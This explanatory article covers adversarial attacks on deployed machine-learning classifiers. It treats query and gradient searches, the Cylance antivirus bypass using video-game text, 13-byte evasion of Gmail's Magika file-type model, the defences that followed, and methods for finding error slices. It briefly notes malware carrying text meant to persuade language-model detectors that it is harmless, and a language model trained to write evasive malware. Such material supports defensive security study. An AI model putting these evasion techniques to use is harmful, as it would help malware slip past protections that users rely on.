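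## How does an attacker find errors that testing missed?

An attacker needs only one error within reach of a search, and can find it by using the classifier's result on each input to decide what to try next. Someone running a random test ignores earlier results when drawing the next input, because estimating how common errors are requires a representative sample.

Search can find a failure in far fewer attempts than random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing by random testing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials, or about 3/ε by the rule of three. They compared the two methods on programs that control simulated bodies and vehicles, which are not classifiers but raise the same problem. For a program that kept a humanoid figure standing, random testing took a median of 110,000 attempts to find a starting position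 from which the figure fell, and search took 33. For a program that drove a car, the medians were 1,000 and 5.

The search used a second network to predict which starting conditions were risky. The finished programs failed too rarely to provide training data for it, so the researchers used records from earlier in the programs' training, when they failed more often. This works only if the early and late versions fail in similar ways. Similarly, an attacker can practise on a classifier that resembles the target, which helps to the extent that attacks on one also work on the other.

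### Errors that 20 million tests missed

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million new ones and found no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was probably below 1.5 in 10 million.

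They then searched for errors, moving only along the spheres so that every point they tried was a valid input. They found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 away from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network from the same study shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If the axes are rotated in the right way, this network calculates

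α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's come from training. It assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total is above 1. It is perfectly accurate only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1.

On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the α's. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the α's that are too high and too low cancel out and the network gives the right answer. An attacker can instead choose a point along a single axis whose α is above 1, so no other α offsets it. After training on a million points, 325 of the network's 500 α's were wrong, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues estimated its true error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰.

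These errors weren't inevitable, since the same simple network got every α right when it trained on far more data. The researchers' search also found no errors in the first network when they trained it on versions of the problem with fewer than 100 dimensions.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the effect of dimension most clearly. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who may change each input value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

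ε × m × n.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, each between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by 0.01, which is hard to see, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the score is in log odds, this multiplies the odds of the attacker's preferred class by about 3 million.

Suppose that someone makes changes of the same size but chooses each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift in the score is √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.04, which changes the odds by about 4%. The chance that random directions would move the score by even 1 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, so a tester who added this kind of noise to pictures would almost certainly never discover that a shift of 15 was possible.

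Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction worst for the classifier, it got 99% wrong. Changes this large are visible, but people can still read the digits. The pattern of changes consisted of the signs of the model's weights and didn't look related to 3s and 7s, so even with a model this simple, an owner would have had trouble recognising the pattern as the weakness.

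### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each input value, since the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. But for any given picture, an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. These sensitivities are called the gradient. Engineers calculate gradients during training to decide how to adjust the weights, and the same method works for the input. One calculation covers every pixel, so the attacker doesn't need to test them one by one.

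Goodfellow and colleagues treated the gradient as if it were the weights of a linear classifier and changed every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the network's error. One such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A similar network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 photographs altered in the same way.

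Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, explain that the best possible change to an input is usually too hard to compute. This doesn't protect the classifier, because an attacker can use any change that produces a wrong answer. They report that three standard gradient methods succeed nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models on common benchmarks.

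There is less agreement on why the gradient works so well. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were strictly true, a picture and its crafted version should fall in the same region. Instead, they fell in different regions, and the path between them tended to cross more regions than a path in a random direction. This is evidence against the explanation, but the method can still work because it only needs the gradient to point in a useful direction, and a surface made of many flat pieces can still slope the same way overall.

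Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. A tree's score usually stays the same when an input value changes slightly, then jumps when the value crosses a threshold. Yet *Learning Securely*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph found large collections of trees to be highly vulnerable to crafted inputs too. The EMBER2024 file detector is a model of this general type, so its owner can't assume that the lack of a gradient makes it safe.

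### What errors in noise reveal

Random noise is a poor way to attack a classifier, but the classifier's errors on noisy inputs can help its owner estimate how close the nearest error is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out the connection for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each input value.

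Suppose the classifier gets a picture right, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the picture. Noise pushes the picture in thousands of directions at once, but only the push straight toward the boundary matters. The size of that push also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are. The error rate in noise is therefore the chance that this one number exceeds d:

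error rate = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate).

For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and the error rate in noise is 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is about 39 for a picture with 150,528 values. The classifier classifies the picture correctly after 99% of random changes of that length, but a change of length 0.23 in the right direction is enough to reach an error.

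Reducing the error rate helps little. If the classifier gets only one noisy picture in a million wrong, Φ⁻¹ is about −4.75 and the boundary is 0.48 away. The error rate has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but the distance has only doubled. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with stronger noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. They could hardly see changes smaller than 5 on ImageNet pictures.

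Real boundaries aren't flat, so the researchers tested how well the formula works for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled a picture of a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. When the researchers searched for any wrong class, they found an error only 0.024 away. So an owner who uses the formula for one kind of mistake can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind. The formula can also underestimate the distance, and in one CIFAR-10 example the error they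 found was farther away than predicted.

The assumption fails more seriously for some classifiers trained to resist attack. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the formula more than the others, and its errors were farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. The clearest exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. Small changes to a pixel have no effect on such a network, but strong noise can still flip the pixel. With noise at σ = 0.3, this network got 78.2% of digits right, while an ordinary one got 96.9%.

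A version of the result also holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier's error rate in a given amount of noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures must lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. Ford and colleagues found that their five networks were already close to the limit, so making those networks much more resistant to small changes in noisy pictures would require reducing their error rates in noise. The MNIST network can be an exception because the guarantee covers the noisy pictures, not the original one.

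An owner can measure a classifier's error rate on inputs with added noise without designing an attack, so the rate is a useful warning. But it gives only a rough estimate of how far an input is from the nearest error, and the owner still doesn't know which change leads to that error or what feature the change affects.

### Searching through the front door

In a black-box attack, the attacker has to search by sending the system inputs, called queries. In the linear example, an attacker who could see exact scores would need about 150,000 queries to learn every weight by changing one value at a time. In practice attackers usually need far fewer, because they can change many values together and don't need to learn all the weights.

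*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimated the gradient by comparing the scores of many slightly altered copies of a picture. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changed the color of randomly placed squares instead, without estimating a gradient, and kept a change only when it moved the score closer to a misclassification. Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this took an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another network, the median was 1, meaning that the initial striped pattern was often enough.

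An attacker who sees only the final answer learns less from each query, since most small changes to the input leave the answer the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, started from an input that was already misclassified, such as random noise, and moved it gradually toward the original picture, rejecting any step that made the answer correct again. The final images differed from the originals about as little as those produced by the best gradient methods. However, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, this attack originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods they measured needed only hundreds or thousands.

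| Study | What the attacker sees | Goal | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Scores for all classes | A chosen wrong class | 11,550 |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Top class and its score | A chosen wrong class | 49,624 |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Top class only | A chosen wrong class | 2.7 million |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Scores for all classes | Any wrong class | 24 |
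| Debenedetti and colleagues | Top class only | Any wrong class | 328 |

The first four rows use the same network design, Inception v3, and the same limit on the change to each pixel. The last row uses a ResNet-50 and a somewhat tighter limit, and shows the method that needed the fewest queries among those Debenedetti and colleagues measured. Forcing one particular wrong answer out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any error, so the large drop in queries between the studies doesn't come from better methods alone. The first three rows isolate the effect of hiding information. Removing the scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold, but the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

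Queries can be cheap. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues noted that one commercial image filter cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would cost about $22 and 2.7 million would cost about $6,500.

For a security system, the fee may be the smallest part of the cost. A filter that blocks a query as malicious may also alert somebody or suspend the account that sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

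(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged).

Between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged in the existing attacks measured. The attack that needed 328 queries had 244 of them flagged. If a flagged query costs the attacker 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, those 244 account for more than 99.8% of the total cost.

The same researchers redesigned several attacks to trigger fewer flags, and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of these reductions required many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that the researchers' most effective attack made about 10 million queries for every 1,000 flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Low query counts in the laboratory therefore show that a classifier is easy to search, but it may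 still be hard to attack in a system that monitors its users.

An attacker can avoid much of this exposure by training a substitute, a model that imitates the target's answers. They can then search privately for inputs that fool the substitute and rely on those inputs to fool the target too, an effect called transfer. In an experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow sent 800 queries to each of two classifiers, one hosted by Amazon and one by Google. The inputs they then crafted fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time and the Google classifier 89% of the time.

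### Why one reusable weakness is worth more than many errors

Those 800 queries produced many crafted inputs, whereas each query count in the table is for a single picture. A change that works on many inputs greatly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs per success. Suppose it takes 10,000 queries to find an error. If the error works only once, each success takes 10,000 queries. If the attacker has instead found a change that works on one new input in ten, each further success takes about ten queries. After 1,000 successes, the average is about 20 queries per success, including the original search.

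The number of errors a classifier makes is therefore a poor measure of its security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) disagreed among themselves about this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Most of the paper treats a classifier that makes mistakes on more of its possible inputs as easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, argued separately that security usually depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is the one-step gradient attack. Its inputs make up a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, so a random test would never include one, but an attacker can produce them at will.

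An attacker can also reuse an accuracy gap on a whole slice if they can move new inputs into that slice. The attacker only needs to know that the gap exists, while the owner usually needs to know its cause to predict where else the classifier will fail. But frequent use gives the owner more chances to notice the pattern.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that much research on crafted inputs assumes an unrealistic attacker, who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Pirates streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers won't mind.

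Natural errors may take even less effort to find. An attacker who can choose among many inputs can submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call the "test set attack". The EMBER2024 detector misses about 5.5% of malicious files, so an attacker choosing such files at random would need about 18 attempts on average to get one past it. Gilmer's team also describe Twitter users who fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs with everyday objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. In their own experiment, they drew lines at random across MNIST digits and submitted them to a classifier with the best defence then known against small changes. The median number of queries before an error was six.

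More recent work on security systems supports part of this objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade these systems. Outsiders rarely have the model's weights, and simple changes made without knowing the model are much easier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may avoid gradients, but notes that they could still make random changes and keep the ones that work best. The gradient mainly saves effort by showing which parts of a file are worth changing.

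The objection is strong against the usual limits on the attacker and against the idea that gradients are the main danger. It is weaker against search in general, because low-effort methods don't suit every goal. An attacker who will settle for any malicious file that gets through can rely on natural errors, but one who needs a particular file to get through, and finds that the detector catches it, has to change that file and keep it working. Resistance to tiny changes is therefore too narrow a goal for the classifier's owner. A defence that makes the classifier worse on ordinary inputs can even help an attacker who was already going to send them.

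## What happened when deployed classifiers were attacked?

Researchers have attacked several commercial products to find out whether weaknesses like these matter in practice. Two attacks are especially well documented, one on an antivirus program in 2019 and the other on Gmail's attachment scanning in 2025. In both, the researchers had a copy of the model and could practise on it in private.

### An antivirus program that trusted a video game

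Cylance's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, was built around a neural network that scored each file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to make the network approve malware it had already recognised, which they described in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

The network classified each file using 7,000 features. Some described the file's structure, which is hard to change without breaking the program. Many others recorded whether the file contained particular pieces of text, and anyone can add text that a program never uses. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that the network treated text from certain trusted programs as too strong a sign that a file was benign. They got the idea from a separate part of the product, a list of a few dozen exceptions that could override the network. One exception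 was for a popular online game. When they added text from the game to malicious files, without changing the malicious code, the network scored most of the files as benign.

Cylance's score for Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, went from −852 to +999. In a sample of 384 malicious files, the average score went from about −920 to +630 and about 84% of the files passed, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). A variant of the method raised this to 88.54%, or 340 files. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the project, including the write-up, took about a week. He and Zini, who described themselves as "not AI experts", had the network's weights because the product runs on customers' computers, but they didn't need a gradient-based search.

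Cylance knew that it had made an exception for the game, but apparently not how much the network had come to rely on the game's text. Ryan Permeh, its founder and chief scientist, told Vice that in learning what good files look like, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". Ashkenazy thought the trouble began when the network flagged harmless games as malicious. If he was right, correcting that accuracy gap created the weakness by making the network treat the games' text as strong evidence that a file was safe. This shortcut worked as long as only games contained the text.

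SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game* attributed the bias to the exception list. The list was probably more a clue to the problem than the mechanism of the attack. A file could benefit from the list directly only if it resembled a listed program across thousands of features, and Ashkenazy and Zini had dismissed that as impractical.

### How well did the patch work?

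BlackBerry (2019) replied on July 21, three days after Skylight went public. The company confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that the product had other protections, such as memory defence and script control. This objection has some force, since a malicious file that the network misclassifies may still fail to infect a machine. But Ashkenazy and Zini had also run altered files on machines with the product active, and it didn't stop the files. They didn't specify which of the other protections were switched on, so the test doesn't show how a fully configured system would have performed.

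Skylight and Cylance also reported different success rates. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a group that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives Skylight's rate as about 85% and Cylance's as 50%. Cylance may have tested different files, but it didn't publish enough detail to explain the gap. CERT concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

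BlackBerry's patch added checks to detect tampering when the software extracts a file's features. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

CERT expected this to stop attacks that used Skylight's specific text and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it also judged that "the remaining features almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT inferred this from other neural networks, such as those that recognise faces, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether files were as easy to manipulate.

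The later evidence is mixed. BlackBerry asked a testing company, SE Labs, to attack the patched product with Skylight's technique and some others. *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (BlackBerry, September 6, 2019) reported that the product had detected every variation. The next day Skylight said the original bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Both reports can be true, since they may concern different editions. Neither report shows whether CERT was right, because a product that stops every variation tested can still miss an untested one.

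People also disagreed about whether this was a software flaw. Ashkenazy and Zini hadn't warned the company first, because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called that irresponsible. The code had worked as written, and the fault was in what the network had learned. Ashkenazy argued that a real fix would mean choosing new features, relying much less on text and retraining the model, which is a bigger job than sending out a description of a new virus.

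### A test that could have found it

Adding unused text to a malicious program doesn't make it harmless, so it shouldn't make the program's score much more benign. Cylance could have checked this by adding text from many benign programs to known malware and looking for large changes in the score. This test didn't require understanding all 7,000 features or suspecting games in particular, though the exception list was an obvious place to start. An ordinary test set was unlikely to reveal the problem, because malware rarely contains text from that game unless someone puts it there.

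The general problem was already known. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that attackers "routinely" add features of clean files to malware, for example by signing it with a trusted certificate. In late 2018, months before Skylight's announcement, the company had deployed a type of classifier designed to resist this, following research from the University of California, Berkeley. In its simplest form, the classifier calculates

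score = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and a higher score means more malicious. Since no weight is negative, adding a feature can never lower the score. This is called a monotonic model.

Suppose a file has two suspicious features, worth 3 points and 2 points. In an ordinary model, adding ten pieces of clean text worth −1 each would cut its score from 5 to −5. In a monotonic model with the same two positive weights, the score would stay at 5. To lower it, the attacker would have to remove or hide a suspicious feature, which the malware may need.

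Microsoft found that monotonic models caught less malware overall than unrestricted ones, so it ran them alongside its other classifiers. One monotonic model was the only model to block certain malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft called these models "key to preventing" attacks like Skylight's. The math supports this claim for a monotonic model on its own, but how well the whole product is protected depends on how Microsoft combines that model's score with the others.

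### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

Gmail handles too many attachments to run every malware scanner on every file. It first checks each file for known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One tool it uses for identification is Magika, a neural network developed at Google. Google reported that Magika's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, was 12% higher than that of earlier rule-based tools. As a result, Google could send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

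In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with this arrangement. The team, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

Magika's developers hadn't designed it to resist attack, and had said so publicly. They had also released its weights, which Gmail was using. The network reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. This makes it fast, but an attacker can ignore the rest of the file, which may be several megabytes long.

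The first test used 1,130 files, ten of each type Magika recognised, and did not require an altered file to still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify the file 90% of the time. The second test covered seven common formats and allowed only changes that kept the file working. Reaching 90% then took 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads. With more changes, every attack succeeded.

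The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, so it doesn't mean that 90% of malware would get through Gmail. The researchers had also picked their test files by type, not because they were malicious. They demonstrated the full attack with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account they controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they had to fool the older file-type tools too. They also removed the .pdf ending from its name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. Without the ending, some recipients would be less likely to open the file, or unable to open it.

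### How better accuracy created a weak point

A made-up example shows how a more accurate component can leave a system exposed. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs, while any other scanner catches 5%. If the old tool identifies 87% of PDFs correctly, the system catches

0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 83.3%

of malicious PDFs. A new tool that is right 99% of the time raises this to 94.1%. But if an attacker can make the new tool wrong 90% of the time, the system catches only 14%. The PDF scanner is as good as ever, but it sees only one in ten of the attacker's files.

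The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the PDF scanner, which may be much harder to fool than Magika, the tool in front of it. Replacing Magika with the old tools wouldn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues point out that people already knew how to fool those by exploiting differences between how a detection tool and an ordinary application read a file. Magika was better for ordinary traffic, and Gmail relied on it for the file types where it was most useful, so any weakness in Magika on those types was also a weakness in Gmail.

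Google's engineers could have run a standard attack on Magika before Gmail relied on it. Once the model was public, anyone could, and its developers invited people to try. Such a test would have shown how easy Magika was to fool. To see why this mattered, Gmail's engineers would also have had to trace which later checks depended on Magika's answer. Its accuracy figures couldn't have shown them this, because they measure only how well it identifies files.

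### Making the attack harder

The researchers then looked for a way to protect Gmail while leaving the public version of Magika available. Gmail would use a private model with secret weights, so an attacker would have to train substitute models and hope that attacks on those also worked on Gmail's. The researchers assumed the attacker knew which defence was used, but not its secret settings.

| Change to the private model | Result |
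|---|---|
| Retrain with a new random seed | With one substitute, 35% of attacks succeed at 10 bytes; with many, nearly as effective as attacking the model directly |
| Use a different network design | Harder with one substitute, easier with many varied ones |
| Read different parts of the file | More than 90% of attacks succeed with enough substitutes |
| Train on crafted inputs | Resists small changes; ordinary accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when training covers 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 |
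| Make its gradients unlike the public model's | Helps against one substitute, much less against many |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20% of attacks succeed at 50 bytes, with 512 substitutes |

The last defence borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that repeats a scrambling step at least ten times. The researchers applied the step once to each 16-byte block and trained the network on the result. Substitute models trained with other keys learn from differently scrambled data, so attacks on them transfer poorly. More rounds lowered the network's accuracy because they hid too much of the pattern it needs. One round added less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses this defence in Gmail.

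The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 is large, but it doesn't measure the defence alone. The attacker had the actual weights in the first case and only substitute models in the second. The table gives a better comparison, because keeping the weights secret did little by itself against an attacker who could train many models.

A 20% success rate is still useful to someone who can send many files, since one in five would be misrouted. Changing 50 bytes is also easy for an attacker, since nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment. Nasr and colleagues accept that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, and that an attacker with the secret key, or enough queries to the live system, could still succeed. They aimed only to make sure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

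### How often do real attackers do this?

Both cases were research tests. Nasr and colleagues write that there are "very few cases" in which real attackers have used gradients to cause a specific harm to a deployed system. The usual explanation, which they trace to Gilmer and colleagues, is that attackers have easier options. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* similarly argued in 2020 that much less sophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against.

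Attacks on deployed classifiers seem to be common if we count every input that someone altered to fool one. The attackers in Microsoft's case routinely do this by signing malware with trusted certificates. Skylight's method was closer to these simpler attempts to look benign than to a gradient attack. Gradient attacks on deployed products seem to be rare.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATLAS that labels each attack on an AI system as an exercise or an incident. It lists the Cylance case as an exercise, along with successful attacks on an email filter from Proofpoint and a malware detector from Kaspersky. The incidents in the catalogue tend to involve cruder methods:

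- In 2022, researchers at Norton found phishing pages whose makers had altered company logos by hand. The pages got past the model that looked for copied logos, but other parts of the system caught them.
- Between 2020 and 2021, a man got through the identity checks of a company called ID.me using forged licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. He received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments.
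- In 2025, Check Point found a malware prototype containing text meant to persuade detectors based on language models that it was harmless. It didn't work on the models Check Point tested.

The ID.me case may not have involved a classifier error. The man wore the same wig in his selfie as in the licence photograph, so matching the two faces was correct. The failure was accepting the licence. The attack was serious, but it is weak evidence that criminals exploit the strange features of classifiers found in laboratories.

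We can't tell from a catalogue like this how common such attacks are. Norton's researchers found the altered logos in the logs of a system that had blocked the pages. If an attack fools every layer, the owner may never learn of it, and a company that does find one has little reason to publish it. The small number of documented cases is some evidence that gradient attacks are rare, but it doesn't rule out attacks that nobody noticed.

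The balance could also change as attacks become easier to automate. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, researchers at the security company Outflank spent three months training an open-source language model to produce malware that could evade Microsoft's antivirus product. It succeeded about 8% of the time. This 2025 result also came from a research test, but an attacker with such a tool might accept the failures.

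University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes another, more recent research test, from September 2026, which didn't involve a classifier. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A vehicle that estimated distance from two cameras underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking. Rampazzi noted that repeated patterns such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The team changed how the systems handle repeated patterns instead of only training them on more examples.

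### Why the arrangement of layers matters

CERT and Skylight both recommended combining machine learning with older methods such as signatures, which identify known malware. Large products often do this. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes about 30 models running in parallel. Other classifiers and rules about a file's reputation also help reach the final decision.

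But several layers help only if later ones can catch what earlier ones miss. The phishing pages failed because other models also examined them and contributed to the decision. In Gmail, a mistake by Magika could keep a file from reaching the scanner most likely to catch it. Cylance's product had signatures and hand-written rules, Permeh told Vice, but the neural network took precedence over them.

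Layers can also share weaknesses. If two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files and their errors are independent, 1% of malicious files will get past both. If half of the files that get past the first also get past the second, 5% will get past both. Attacks often transfer between classifiers trained on similar data, so a second classifier may add less protection than expected from its accuracy. A different kind of check, such as watching what a program does when it runs, may add more.

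Microsoft runs many of its models on its own servers, so attackers can't test attacks on them in private, as Skylight did with Cylance's. They have to skip testing or do it where Microsoft can watch.

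## Can sorting the errors reveal where a classifier is weak?

Testing a classifier gives its owner a list of the inputs it got wrong. If many of them share a property, the owner may have found a weak slice without suspecting it beforehand. People can look for such patterns by eye, and several research groups have built programs that look for them automatically.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

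*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that the classifier had missed and found that many had no drain.

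The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the researchers could measure the two groups separately. The classifier gave a random X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without 87% of the time overall, 94% when the collapsed lung had a drain and 77% when it didn't. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the classifier did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. It had apparently learned to use the drain as a shortcut.

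Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "collapsed lung" contains several kinds of cases that nobody has labelled separately, and the classifier performs much worse on some of them than on others.

They tried three ways of finding such groups. The first was to have experts list and label the important subgroups in advance. This showed that a hip-fracture classifier caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, though experts can only list subgroups they have thought of. The second was to review the errors by eye, as the radiologist did, which depends on somebody spotting the pattern. The third was to have a program group the collapsed-lung X-rays by the network's internal activity, then compare a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person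 comparing them would have had a good chance of noticing. The same program was little help on a collection of bone X-rays, where the known subgroups were about equally common in both groups.

It is easier to split the results by information already in the patients' records, such as age or sex. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have.

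### What counts as an error slice

An error slice is a group of inputs on which the classifier does clearly worse than usual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the standard definition. A group S is an error slice if

E[ ℓ(x) | x in S ] − E[ ℓ(x) ] > τ,

where ℓ(x) is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on input x, and τ is a threshold that the owner picks. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. If a classifier gets 5% of all inputs wrong and 30% of night-time photographs wrong, the difference is 0.25. Night-time photographs are then an error slice at τ = 0.2 but not at τ = 0.3.

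Researchers also want a slice to be coherent, meaning that a person can say what its members have in common. Without this requirement, the set of all misclassified inputs would satisfy the formula perfectly, but the owner would learn nothing from it.

### How an automated search works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that is a good example of these searches. It uses three steps, and an owner needs a fourth to check the result.

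**Domino represents each input as a vector**, or list of numbers, using a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. CLIP gives similar vectors to a picture and a phrase that fits it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains a difficulty with using the classifier's own internal activity instead. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task, and this may be the variation behind the errors. In tests on ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that slices based on the classifier's own activity were nearly 15 percentage points less accurate than those based on CLIP. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a false clue, presumably because its activity then had to represent that clue.

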